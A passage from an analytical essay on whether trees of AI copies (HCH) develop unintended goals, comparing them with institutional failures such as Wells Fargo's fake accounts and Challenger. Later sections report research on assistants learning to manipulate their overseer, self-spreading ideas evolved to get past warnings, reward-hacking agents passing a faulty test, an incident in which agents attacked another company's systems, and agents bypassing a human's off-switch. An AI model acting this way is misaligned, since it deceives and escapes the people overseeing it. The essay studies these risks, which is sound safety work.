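This record strongly suggests that the wish to keep the organization going shaped the choice. A charity that ranked causes only by the suffering it could relieve would have discussed the choice differently. One journalist asked whether a private charity with such a broad program was just creating a large fund under its own control, and O'Connor prepared for reporters to call the program a blank check.

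That still doesn't make survival an emergent goal. O'Connor and his staff chose the new cause knowingly and announced it at a televised press conference. Volunteers who disliked it could stop knocking on doors. One of the researchers, the sociologist David Sills, published *The Volunteers* in 1957. He expected the foundation to find a new purpose and didn't regard this as a betrayal of the old one. A network of that size takes two decades to build, and someone who gave a dime in 1945 because she cared about sick children might well have been glad to see it put to further use.

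Self-interest explains part of the decision, because the paid staff had jobs to lose. It explains less about the volunteers, who stood to lose only friendships and a sense of purpose. None of the three outcomes fits perfectly, but value drift comes closest, because what donors would pay for became part of the standard for deciding whom to help.

The Townsend movement, which the sociologist Sheldon Messinger described in 1955, is a clearer case of survival as a goal. It began in the 1930s as a mass campaign for old-age pensions. After Social Security took away most of its cause and its members drifted off, the remaining organization sold vitamins and put on social events to support itself. Even in this case, the people running it presumably wanted it to continue.

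### Two million accounts

In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, announced that employees of the bank Wells Fargo had been opening accounts without customers' consent. The bank's own analysis had found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers might not have authorized. The bank paid $185 million to the bureau, another federal regulator and Los Angeles. A wider review the next year raised the number of accounts to about 3.5 million. In 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay another $3 billion to settle federal investigations, and admitted that the misconduct had lasted from 2002 to 2016.

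The bank wanted each household to hold eight of its products. Branch employees had sales targets, and those who missed them could lose their jobs. After their own investigation, the bank's independent directors reported in April 2017 that people in the branch network called the sales plans "50/50 plans" because managers expected that only half the regions could meet them. An internal report from 2004 had already warned that cases of faked sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and that employees felt they couldn't reach their goals without cheating.

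Between 2011 and 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for this kind of conduct. Their replacements were given the same targets, and the cheating continued. When an account had to contain money before it counted as a sale, some employees briefly moved a customer's savings into it. Some entered false phone numbers so that the bank couldn't reach the customer to ask about the service. Merton's 1938 essay *Social Structure and Anomie* describes groups that care so much about a goal that they permit any method of reaching it. He saw them as the opposite extreme from groups that follow rules for their own sake.

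Wells Fargo therefore comes close to passing the test for an emergent goal, since its staff and methods changed while the goal stayed the same. But each employee was trying to keep a job, which is enough to explain why new employees also cheated and looked for ways around the checks. Senior managers also chose the goal when they set the targets, and they reported the resulting figures to investors as a sign of the bank's strength.

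Nobody at the top seems to have wanted the fake accounts themselves. By the regulator's figures, they brought in roughly $2.4 million in fees, a little over a dollar per account, and they cost the bank billions. The people in charge of the branches had the facts for more than a decade and mostly blamed dishonest individuals, so they can't plead collective error. This was Kerr's folly on a huge scale, and ordinary self-interest explains nearly all of it. The bank dropped its product sales goals for branch staff in October 2016.

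### The night before Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven crew members. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The temperature at launch was 36°F. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that O-rings had shown heat damage on every earlier launch below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer.

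Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had seen the danger. On a call the evening before the launch, they recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers attacked their evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then approved the launch. The NASA officials who had the final say never heard that anyone had objected.

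The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reported that managers had largely followed the safety rules. She had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken the rules to protect a schedule.

According to Vaughan, the trouble had built up over years. The designers never meant hot gas to reach the O-rings. When it damaged one in 1981, on the second shuttle flight, engineers worked out how much of a ring could be lost without breaking the seal, and judged the risk acceptable. They compared damage on later flights with what they had already accepted, and came to expect it even though it showed that the joint wasn't working as intended. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. She also thought that pressure to launch had become so familiar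 that nobody recognized it as pressure, and that warnings became weaker as they passed up the hierarchy in shorter and shorter summaries.

Some critics think this account excuses the people involved too easily. Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his work on industrial accidents, argued that Vaughan attributed the decision to culture when managers had used their power to overrule engineers that evening. The philosopher Robert Allinson objected that people who had heard explicit warnings were responsible for ignoring them. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Six months before the accident, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew.

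The two sides are partly explaining different things. Customer pressure can explain why four managers changed their minds in one evening, but it is much weaker at explaining why engineers who badly wanted the boosters to work, and had nothing to gain from a disaster, accepted damage to the rings for more than four years.

Most of this was collective error. Once NASA knew what had happened, it grounded the shuttles for over two and a half years and redesigned the joint before flying again. There was also some value drift in how much proof of safety people demanded. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening Thiokol's engineers felt they were being told to prove that it was unsafe.

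In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after foam had struck its wing during launch. Investigators found that NASA had come to treat foam strikes as routine, much as it had earlier treated damaged O-rings, although many of the people involved were different.

### Organizations that kept to their purpose

Michels thought his law applied to every organization, but Drochon points out that Michels had limited direct experience of the labor movement. He was active in the university town of Marburg, where many of the socialist party's members were printers who looked up to educated men, whereas workers in the big cities were more defiant.

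The best-known exception to the law also involves printers. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two parties had competed for decades and members regularly voted their leaders out. The three sociologists thought its circumstances were unusual, but the union shows that organization doesn't always lead to oligarchy.

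Some organizations keep their purpose even when abandoning it would help them survive. After Prohibition ended in 1933, moderate drinking became respectable among the American middle class, and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union could have kept more of its standing by softening its message. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield found in 1955 that it still demanded total abstinence, even as it lost middle-class support. Other organizations close once they achieve their purpose. Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States, shut down within a year of the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in its favor.

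Organizations can also restrain people. Merton noted that formal rules protect a subordinate from a superior's whims and delay action on impulses. Officials resent colleagues who do favors for friends, and this resentment helps keep an office impartial. A group can even make it easier to object. Thiokol's engineers could only advise against a launch, but researchers who studied US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s reported that the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if he saw a danger.

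Famous disasters are a poor guide to how common normalized deviance is, meaning the habit of accepting warning signs as normal. Imagine 1,000 organizations that do dangerous work, 300 of which have this problem. Suppose the chance of a disaster is one in 100 for each of those 300 and one in 1,000 for each of the other 700. On average, the first group will have 3 disasters and the second will have 0.7. Someone who reads only disaster reports will find normalized deviance in about four out of five, although most organizations never had the problem and 99 percent of those that did had no disaster.

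Looking only at failures can also hide a real cause. The charts that Thiokol's engineers showed NASA that evening listed flights with damaged O-rings, including one at 75°F, so cold did not stand out as the cause. The link to cold became obvious when the commission added the flights without O-ring damage.

Surviving organizations are a biased sample too. A survey of American charities today can include the polio foundation, which still exists as the March of Dimes, but it will miss Freedom to Marry, which has closed.

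## How selection among messages and plans can create goals nobody intended

The messages that reach the top of a hierarchy are a biased sample of everything its members wrote, just as surviving organizations are a biased sample of all organizations. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this could badly damage HCH. He imagines a member far down the tree who ignores the question he was given and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument feels compelling, each copy above passes it on. A copy who receives two such messages has to choose between them, and passes on the more gripping one.

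Whatever reaches the top has therefore been selected from a very large number of candidates for getting passed on, whether or not it is true. This can happen even if every copy is honest and doing his best. It is an example of *selection pressure*, the effect of repeatedly keeping some messages, plans or members and discarding others, whatever anyone intends. Christiano had listed ideas that are good at spreading as one way harmful optimization might get into a tree. Wentworth's argument explains how that could happen without anyone scheming.

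The size of the tree makes this worse. In a ten-level tree of 1.1 billion copies, if one in a million goes off on a tangent, there will be about 1,100 stray messages. A message from the bottom has to get past eight copies before the top Hugh reads it. If each copy passes it on half the time, it reaches him 0.4 percent of the time. A catchier message that each copy passes on 90 percent of the time reaches him 43 percent of the time, about 110 times as often, even though each copy is less than twice as likely to pass it on.

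Wentworth also described a more ordinary version, in which people tend to leave out evidence against their own conclusions, often by reflex. A report that omits the doubts is more convincing, so it spreads further, and a small lapse by one copy becomes a large bias at the top.

### The best of 1,024 reports

Suppose 1,024 copies each write a report, and each copy above them reads two reports and forwards the more convincing one. After ten levels, only the most convincing of the 1,024 reports is left, even though no copy compared more than two. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, that report will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average.

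If persuasiveness is half quality and half irrelevant appeal, such as a vivid opening, and the two vary independently along bell curves, the survivor will be about 2.3 standard deviations above average in each. Hugh gets a report that is more persuasive than its quality warrants, but it is also about as good as the highest-quality report out of 60.

This result depends on extreme appeal being as rare as extreme quality, so that the most likely winner is a report that does well on both. But appeal might have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which most reports have ordinary appeal and a few have an enormous amount, perhaps because they frighten the reader. One of those few will then usually win, and its quality will probably be ordinary because its appeal had nothing to do with quality.

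A standard heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that appeal exceeds *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives a formula for the best of *K* draws from this distribution. The median of that best draw grows roughly as *K*^(1/α). With α = 3, the most appealing of 1,024 reports is typically about 11 standard deviations above average in appeal, while the highest-quality report is still only about 3.2 above average in quality. The table shows the surviving report's expected quality, in standard deviations above average.

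| Levels | Reports at the bottom | Quality if appeal follows a bell curve | Quality if appeal is heavy-tailed (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3.4 | 0.03 |

With bell-curve appeal, a bigger tree delivers better reports. With heavy-tailed appeal, it delivers ever more seductive reports of nearly average quality.

Mathematical work on *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people select hard for high scores on that measure, supports both sides of the question. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting harder raises the expected true value without limit if that value has no upper bound and the measure's errors are independent of it and have a light enough tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normally distributed errors do little harm, but with power-law errors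 the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the outcome depends on the link between the error and the goal as well as on the error's tail, and gives an example in which the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. If frightening reports tend to be careless, the report that gets selected could be worse than one picked at random.

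The tournament probably exaggerates the danger for Hugh's tree, because copies there mostly combine reports instead of choosing between them. A copy comparing transit designs needs the reports on both cost and risk, and he selects only when deciding what to leave out of his summary. But all his readers are copies of the same man, so an argument that persuades one of them will probably persuade the rest, whereas a chain of different people would at least have different weaknesses.

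### How assistants could learn to manipulate Hugh

In his critique of amplification, Stuart Armstrong described two other ways for goals to arise. In one, Hugh asks several assistants for a plan, giving each different information or a different part of the problem, and stops when he sees a plan he likes. Distillation then trains the next model on this process, so that model gets better at quickly producing plans Hugh will accept. Armstrong thought a few more rounds could produce assistants extremely skilled at manipulating Hugh, who by then would have only those assistants to help him notice the manipulation.

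Repeating this selection makes it much stronger. Suppose Hugh picks the most appealing of ten plans, and the next model learns to produce plans that are typically as appealing as that one and vary as much as before. Each round adds about 1.5 standard deviations of appeal, so four rounds, in which Hugh looks at only 40 plans, add about 6 standard deviations. To get a plan that appealing from the original model in a single round, he would have to choose from more than a billion.

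Looking for corrupted assistants might not help, because Hugh would then keep the ones that look least corrupted. Some of those would be honest, but Armstrong thought a corrupted assistant might find it easier than an honest one to look perfectly virtuous.

In his other route, a well-meaning Hugh in the middle of the process trusts his own judgment but not that of the later Hughs, who will have more powerful assistants and may miss the nuances of his task. He asks his assistants to find the phrasing that will persuade the people above him, to work out the wider context from the details of his question, and to tell him which tasks to delay. He can test these methods on himself. When distillation copies this behavior, the next model learns to manipulate.

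He needn't be selfish to do any of this, and might even think it his duty. He intends to manipulate somebody, but nobody intends to build a system that manipulates people in general. A corrigible Hugh wouldn't start, since he would want to keep those above him properly informed. But a well-meaning Hugh may not be corrigible, so the risk from this route depends partly on whether the first premise of the argument for amplification is strong enough.

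Armstrong thought both routes would be easy to patch. He was more worried that he had found them after only a little thought, and that fixing flaws until nobody can find another is a poor way to make something safe.

### What might hold selection back

The most promising reply is to check reports against reality. When a reader asked Wentworth whether he would still expect disaster if the people in the tree worked in a laboratory and could run experiments on many of their subquestions, he said he would be a lot more optimistic. In the example with 1,024 reports, suppose an experiment eliminated all but the best tenth before anyone judged how convincing they were. The quality of the chosen report would then average at least 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, however heavy-tailed the distribution of appeal. This helps only with questions that an experiment can settle in time.

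Members could also be told to watch for messages that seem designed to spread. Wentworth expected that copies of himself would watch for such messages and probably resist them, though he wasn't confident. He also distrusted his own optimism, since most people probably believe that an organization made of copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), a paper on false memories that spread through groups of language models, proposes more specific instructions. An agent first works out on its own what it knows, then compares the group's version with that, and has to justify any change of mind.

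Short messages would leave less room for seductive arguments, but also less room to convey understanding. A designer could instead make each copy restate what he has learned in his own words. This should weaken appeals that depend on exact phrasing, but the restatements would also lose some accuracy.

The same reader asked a harder question: if selection among ideas is so destructive, why hasn't it crippled every large civilization? Wentworth answered that it has crippled ours to a pretty significant extent. That is difficult to test without an uncrippled civilization for comparison. But billions of people have been passing one another messages for a long time, and they still manage to build aircraft that fly. The example suggests that selection does less harm where reality returns a verdict quickly, which offers little comfort about a tree that exists to answer questions nobody can check.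 (Wentworth and the researcher Wei Dai also disagreed about how far human institutions are a guide to HCH at all.)

### Ideas that spread among agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread through a group of language models by leading the agents who adopt them to pass them on. To create such ideas, the researchers had a language model write and rewrite candidate messages over several generations, keeping those that spread best.

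In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to spread a belief by sending messages. Concern for whales spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, and they began writing software to translate whale calls. A belief in AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among Haiku agents. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones.

In the other setting, agents met in pairs and then forgot the conversation, so an idea survived only if an agent had saved it in its files. Some ideas kept spreading just as well after losing their original content and the purpose their author gave them. A message about America's dominance turned into one about agents' dependence on a common type of computer system. A call for AI rights became a custom of treating each new agent as real.

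Selection also made some messages better at spreading without any help from the researchers. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran chains of 20 meetings with four messages that told agents to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency or install unknown software. Agents sometimes edited a message as they copied it, for example by adding another agent's endorsement, a growing list of signatures, or praise for each reader for choosing freely. In a later test, some edited versions spread better than the originals. This is Wentworth's mechanism on a small scale, although the originals already contained instructions to copy them, and the researchers had deleted every other file that might have weakened their effect.

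A one-paragraph warning to agents about self-spreading ideas was enough to stop these four messages completely. Using Haiku agents, the researchers then evolved new messages to get around the warning. They tried more than 150 over 15 generations, and none spread beyond one agent. Some warned agents persuaded the agent that had contacted them to clean up its files.

There was also little sign of trouble outside the laboratory. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found about 2,000 posts meant to start something of this kind. A few accounts had written most of the posts in each cluster, and activity generally died down soon after those accounts stopped posting. The researchers concluded that the risk is real but currently limited.

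A group with an emergent goal would find a way around obstacles, but these messages failed at the first serious one, the warning. They may have been easy to recognize, though, because every message that spread well openly told its reader to pass it on, which is exactly what the warning described. The researchers acknowledged that their method was unlikely to produce anything subtler. A reader given the same warning would probably also suspect an urgent message for the person at the top, but would not suspect a transit report whose author had quietly left out his doubts.

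*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that cheating is harder to contain. In 17 experiments, agents worked on programming problems with one wrong test, which every correct program failed. Agents were told not to write code just to pass that test, and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. In most of the experiments, all the agents ran on one OpenAI model. When these agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated.

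Agents working in teams could read a record of one another's earlier programs, each labeled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Only cheats could pass the check, so the record showed cheats as accepted and honest work as rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The faulty check selected for cheating without any agent having to argue for it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Rejecting a cheat evidently does not keep it from influencing agents who can still see it.

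Vaid also placed a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors and the record carried no labels. Over three rounds, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. In smaller teams, the timing of a warning mattered. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabeled, compared with 82 percent if the check had already accepted it.

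Whether the agents' standards changed is less clear. In one experiment, agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. These results look more like conformity, or copying a trick that works, than a lasting goal.

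The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. In a tree made of copies of one model, every copy would share that model's resistance to copying cheats, or lack of it.

### Do groups drift towards ambition?

In 2025, Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argued that selection favors values aimed at long-term influence, because they give an AI a reason to pass them on. Suppose one instance of a model dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and leaves a note about it in a shared memory for later instances. An instance that only wants to finish its task would leave no such note, so over time the memory could fill with the concerns of instances that want influence.

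Redwood Research called this risk speculative and had no clear example of it. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* suggests that developers might remove much of the risk, with little loss of ability in the AI, by asking the AI to look for signs of the problem, repeating safety audits during deployment, and using a monitor that doesn't share the memory. Keeping the memory in readable text would make it easier to check, but might make the AI less competitive. The essay's forum version also includes the prediction that selection among written memories will be "less intense and more benign" than selection during training.

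William Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), took the idea further. He argued that groups of agents that have escaped their instructions will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from, for three reasons:

- **Formation.** An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and more help, so it has more reason to recruit others.
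- **Drift.** If members occasionally pick up new goals, the more ambitious goals give them more reason to seek influence, and so are likelier to spread.
- **Selection.** When developers shut down such groups, the ones that survive will tend to be the most persistent and the best hidden.

Anderson expected these effects to strengthen as agents become more capable, but he called the evidence so far mixed. In an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026, a group of its agents attacked another company's systems, and some cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. The group's aim stayed limited to getting the answers to a test.

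The argument about drift has a gap, which Anderson partly acknowledged. How fast a goal spreads depends on both how often agents try to spread it and how often others accept it. If agents with an ambitious goal try three times as often but succeed a quarter as often, that goal spreads more slowly than a modest one. The experiments on mind viruses suggest that acceptance may be the bigger obstacle. Harmful ideas did worse than benign ones, and agents often made an idea more palatable when they retold it. In one chain, a manifesto for AI supremacy became a plan to keep the system running until humans decided what it was for.

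Shutting down the groups that get caught could leave behind modest groups rather than ambitious ones. A group that wants very little may survive because it gives nobody a reason to look for it, whereas a group that keeps acquiring computers and recruits is easier to notice. Anderson's case is strongest for how groups form, because an agent that can achieve its goal alone has little reason to recruit. But a difficult task can also be narrow, and an agent stuck on an exam question may look for help as eagerly as one that wants to control the world.

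## Would copies with the same values fail as institutions do?

Michels's party leaders needed their salaries, and the insurance clerks in Kerr's example wanted raises. Hugh's copies aren't paid, and they all want the city to have a good transit system. If institutions fail mainly because their members want different things, the history of parties, banks and public agencies is a poor guide to what a tree of copies would do.

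### The exchange between Wei Dai and Wentworth

Wentworth called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and predicted that it would fail as real ones do, though he presented his post as a one-sided statement of his intuitions. Wei Dai objected that real people have different interests, even if most of them are consciously trying to help, and that they are expensive, so institutions have to economize on them. A company may not be able to afford enough people to keep its departments in touch, but an HCH tree can add as many coordinators as needed.

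He took his point about interests from economics, where the standard theories of why firms exist and why markets waste resources assume that participants want different things. Without that assumption, he argued, most of the waste disappears from the models. Monopoly would do no harm, for example, because a monopolist who cared about his customers as much as himself wouldn't raise the price so high that some of them went without.

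Wentworth had studied some of the same theories but drew a different lesson. He thought a major limit on organizations was *credit assignment*, working out which parts of a joint effort led to its success or failure. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, but Wentworth thought information mattered at least as much. If Hugh's transit plan turns out badly, the fault may lie in the tunnel estimate, the ruling on future costs or somebody's summary, and a billion well-meaning copies may not know which.

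Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates had been spending hours each week negotiating rules about takeout food and walks with friends. They then agreed that each person could do as they wished if they estimated the risk of infection and paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The charge spared them the work of explaining what each outing was worth to them and how much it burdened everyone else. They didn't need it to catch cheats, because they trusted one another's figures completely.

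Wei Dai didn't dispute that prices help honest people, but he pointed out that a laborious task needn't be a serious problem for a tree of copies, where labor is free. He also asked how anyone could know from human institutions that assigning credit would stay hard once nobody was trying to claim more than they deserved.

Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly seemed to share a goal and didn't try to manipulate who got credit, yet they still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that people shift blame when an experiment goes wrong as reflexively as they leave out contrary evidence, and that copies of people would have the same reflexes.

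The startups are the right kind of evidence because they come close to holding interests fixed, but the evidence is one man's recollection of a few companies. Their employees also differed in training and vocabulary, which copies of one person would not. The startups were presumably short of time, so they can't show what unlimited labor would do. Wentworth had a separate argument about that. If extra coordinators kept helping, he would expect institutions to hire them until they took up the largest share of the budget, and most institutions don't. He acknowledged a weakness in this argument, which is that managers do the hiring and may not want coordinators competing with them for influence.

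One participant argued, and Wentworth agreed, that an HCH tree also differs from a company in using the same model in every position. Its designers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and every copy will know it, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth thought somebody should test this on people right away if the case for HCH was going to rest on it.

Wei Dai's objection also requires copies to share interests, which identical values don't guarantee. Two copies of a man who wants above all to save his own life have the same values, but they will fight over the last seat in a lifeboat because each wants to save a different life. One person who had thought about being copied expected to cooperate with his copies up to a point, and then to tell himself that he had worked harder than they had and deserved a little extra. Copies share interests only to the extent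 that they care about things outside themselves, such as the transit system.

### Two doctors and one bed

The economist Jacob Marschak set out team theory in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) and later developed it with Roy Radner. Radner (2018) defines a *team* as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. A team's failures therefore have causes other than selfishness.

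Suppose two copies of Dr. Lind run separate wards in a hospital with one free intensive care bed. Each copy has one patient, who is equally likely to be gravely or mildly ill. The bed would do 10 units of good for a gravely ill patient and 2 for a mildly ill one. Each copy knows only her own patient's condition and must decide at once whether to send him. If both send a patient, the resulting delay reduces the good to 2. If neither does, the bed stays empty.

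The obvious rule is for each ward to send its patient only if he is gravely ill. Half the time, exactly one patient is gravely ill, and the bed does 10 units of good. A quarter of the time, both are, and the bed does 2 units. In the remaining quarter, neither is, and the bed does no good. The average is 5.5 units. The copies would average 6 under a cruder rule in which the first ward always sends its patient and the second never does. Somebody who could see both patients would average 8.

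| How the copies decide | Average good done |
|---|---|
| Each sends a patient only if he is gravely ill | 5.5 |
| The first ward always sends, the second never does | 6 |
| Someone who knows both patients' conditions decides | 8 |

The gap between 6 and 8 exists because the information is divided between the copies, and a single phone call would close it. If the first copy says whether her patient is gravely ill, the second can send her own patient whenever the first copy's patient isn't.

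The gap between 5.5 and 6 has a different cause. If each copy expects the other to send only grave cases, they can do better only by changing their rules together. A copy with a gravely ill patient expects 6 units of good from sending him and 5 from keeping him back, so she sends him. Being identical doesn't help the copies and may hurt them, because 5.5 is the best they can do if both follow the same rule, even if that rule involves tossing coins. To reach 6, they need something that tells them apart, such as a ward number, and an agreement on how to use it.

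Some philosophers and economists think people can solve this part of the problem by reasoning differently. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, discuss the idea that a team can count as an agent whose members use *team reasoning*. Each copy would ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what she'll probably do?", and then do her part. If it's clear from the ward numbers who does what, copies who know that they all reason this way could settle on the better rule without a meeting, though they still couldn't see each other's patients.

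Both shortfalls are collective errors, since the copies would happily adopt a better rule if somebody showed them one.

### How hard it is to plan for a team

Finding the best rule takes a few minutes for two wards and one bed, but it can be practically impossible for larger teams. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* summarizes the known results for a single round of decisions. Radner found that simple linear rules are best in the special case where uncertainty follows a bell curve and the penalty for an error grows with its square. But John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every case and doubt that one exists.

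Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied teams that act over many rounds. They compared three versions of the planning problem, in which the planner wants to maximize the total reward over a limited number of steps:

| Who acts | Difficulty | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent who sees the whole situation | P-complete | A computer can find the best plan in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size |
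| One agent who sees part of it | PSPACE-complete | Probably no such method exists, and known exact methods can take exponential time |
| Two or more agents who share one reward and each see different parts | NEXP-complete | No such method exists, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time |

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor that has an astronomical number of squares, where only certain tiles may lie side by side. Each of two agents learns the position of one random square and names a tile for it without knowing the other's square. They lose a point if their answers couldn't belong to the same properly tiled floor. To be sure of never losing a point, both must start with the same complete and correct tiling in mind. Planning for the two agents is therefore at least as hard as tiling the floor.

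A lone agent can work out what to do in each situation separately. In a team, the best response to what one member sees depends on what the others will do after seeing things hidden from her, so the planner has to choose everyone's rules together. The number of combinations grows very quickly. If two members each get one of two signals at every step and then choose one of two actions, there are about 268 million combinations for three steps and 2 × 10³⁷ for five. If 1.1 billion copies of Hugh each checked a billion combinations a second, checking them all for five steps would take about 600 billion years. Better methods avoid most of that checking, but the theorem shows that no method can be fast on every problem of this kind.

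This is a good reply to the hope that shared values and free labor make coordination easy, but it applies only to teams whose members can't tell one another everything. If they all had the same information, the problem would be no harder in kind than planning for one agent. Hugh's copies can send messages, but each has limited time to read them.

The theorem assumes that every member of the team wants to maximize the same reward, so it doesn't address whether the team's values are good or bad. A team that can't find the best plan for that reward will use a worse plan for the same reward. The theorem also concerns finding the exact best plan in the worst cases, while organizations get by with decent plans. The danger to values is indirect, because copies who can't work out a good plan may fall back on searching for one.

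### Corrigible agents that don't add up to a corrigible group

Christiano hoped that a tree could preserve corrigibility even if it couldn't preserve Hugh's exact values. That hope fails if corrigible members can form an incorrigible group.

The usual starting point is the off-switch game. In the original version, from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a machine can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The machine is uncertain of the action's value. If the human judges well, waiting lets good actions go ahead and stops harmful ones, so the machine has a reason to wait.

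The human may also make mistakes. Suppose the machine's estimate of the benefit follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how error-prone the human is. The machine waits only if μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, it waits as long as it expects a benefit between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it decides without the human, because it is sure enough of the answer that the human's mistakes are the greater risk.

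In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked what happens with more than one machine. An early version of the paper uses the example of two nations whose AI systems have both detected a threat to the undersea cable network. Each system can respond at once, wait for its government or shut down. Each cell lists nation 1's payoff first and nation 2's second.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
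|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each system is corrigible when the other is off, because its nation gets 5 if it waits and 4 if it acts. When both are on, there are two *equilibria*, outcomes that neither system can improve for its own nation by changing only its own choice. In one, both wait and each nation gets 6. In the other, both act and each nation gets 3, and a system that waited instead would get its nation only 2. If neither system shuts down, each does better to act once it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. Two careful systems could therefore ignore both governments because each expects the other to do so.

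This failure depends on conflicting interests. Suppose each system cared equally about both nations and so wanted to maximize the sum of their payoffs. If one system acted, that sum would be 6 whether the other acted or waited. Neither system would have any reason to bypass its government, and both would gain by waiting together. Two copies of one fair-minded person would be in this position unless they were told to represent rival countries.

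Agrawal and colleagues used the two nations only as an illustration. In their formal model, every agent and the human receive the same actual payoff, and the agents differ only in what they expect it to be. In the published version, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, under one marketing manager. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. Each agent expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other's, with σ and β both set to 1.

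Each agent would wait if the other were off, since it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. When both are on, they expect the following, with agent 1's figure first:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both waited, each would expect about 0.4. But agent 1 does slightly better by acting, because the manager, if left to decide, might run only the campaign that agent 1 thinks is bad. Agent 2 then does better by acting too. In the only equilibrium, both agents override the manager, and each expects less than if both had waited.

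These agents share an interest but aren't a team in Radner's sense, because they have opposite beliefs. If they pooled their evidence and came to expect about zero profit from each campaign, neither would want to act just because the other did. Two copies of Hugh with the same evidence would have no obvious reason to disagree so sharply, although copies who had each spent a month on one campaign might.

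Agrawal and colleagues also found that corrigible agents always make a corrigible group, however many there are and whatever they believe, if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it can't change which is best. In general, when one agent acts, another will wait if the value its own action would add to the first falls within the single-agent range.

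This can fail when the combined benefit of the actions differs even slightly from the sum of their separate benefits. Suppose two agents each expect a benefit of 0.4 from their own action, and the two actions are worth 0.15 more together than separately. Each agent waits if the other does, but if the other acts, its own action is worth 0.55, so it acts too. This happens even if the agents have identical beliefs. If the two benefits are independent, a single agent choosing between both actions and neither would wait. Its expected benefit would be 0.95, but the greater uncertainty would raise the limit for acting to 1. Dividing one decision between two agents can therefore remove the deference that a single agent would have shown.

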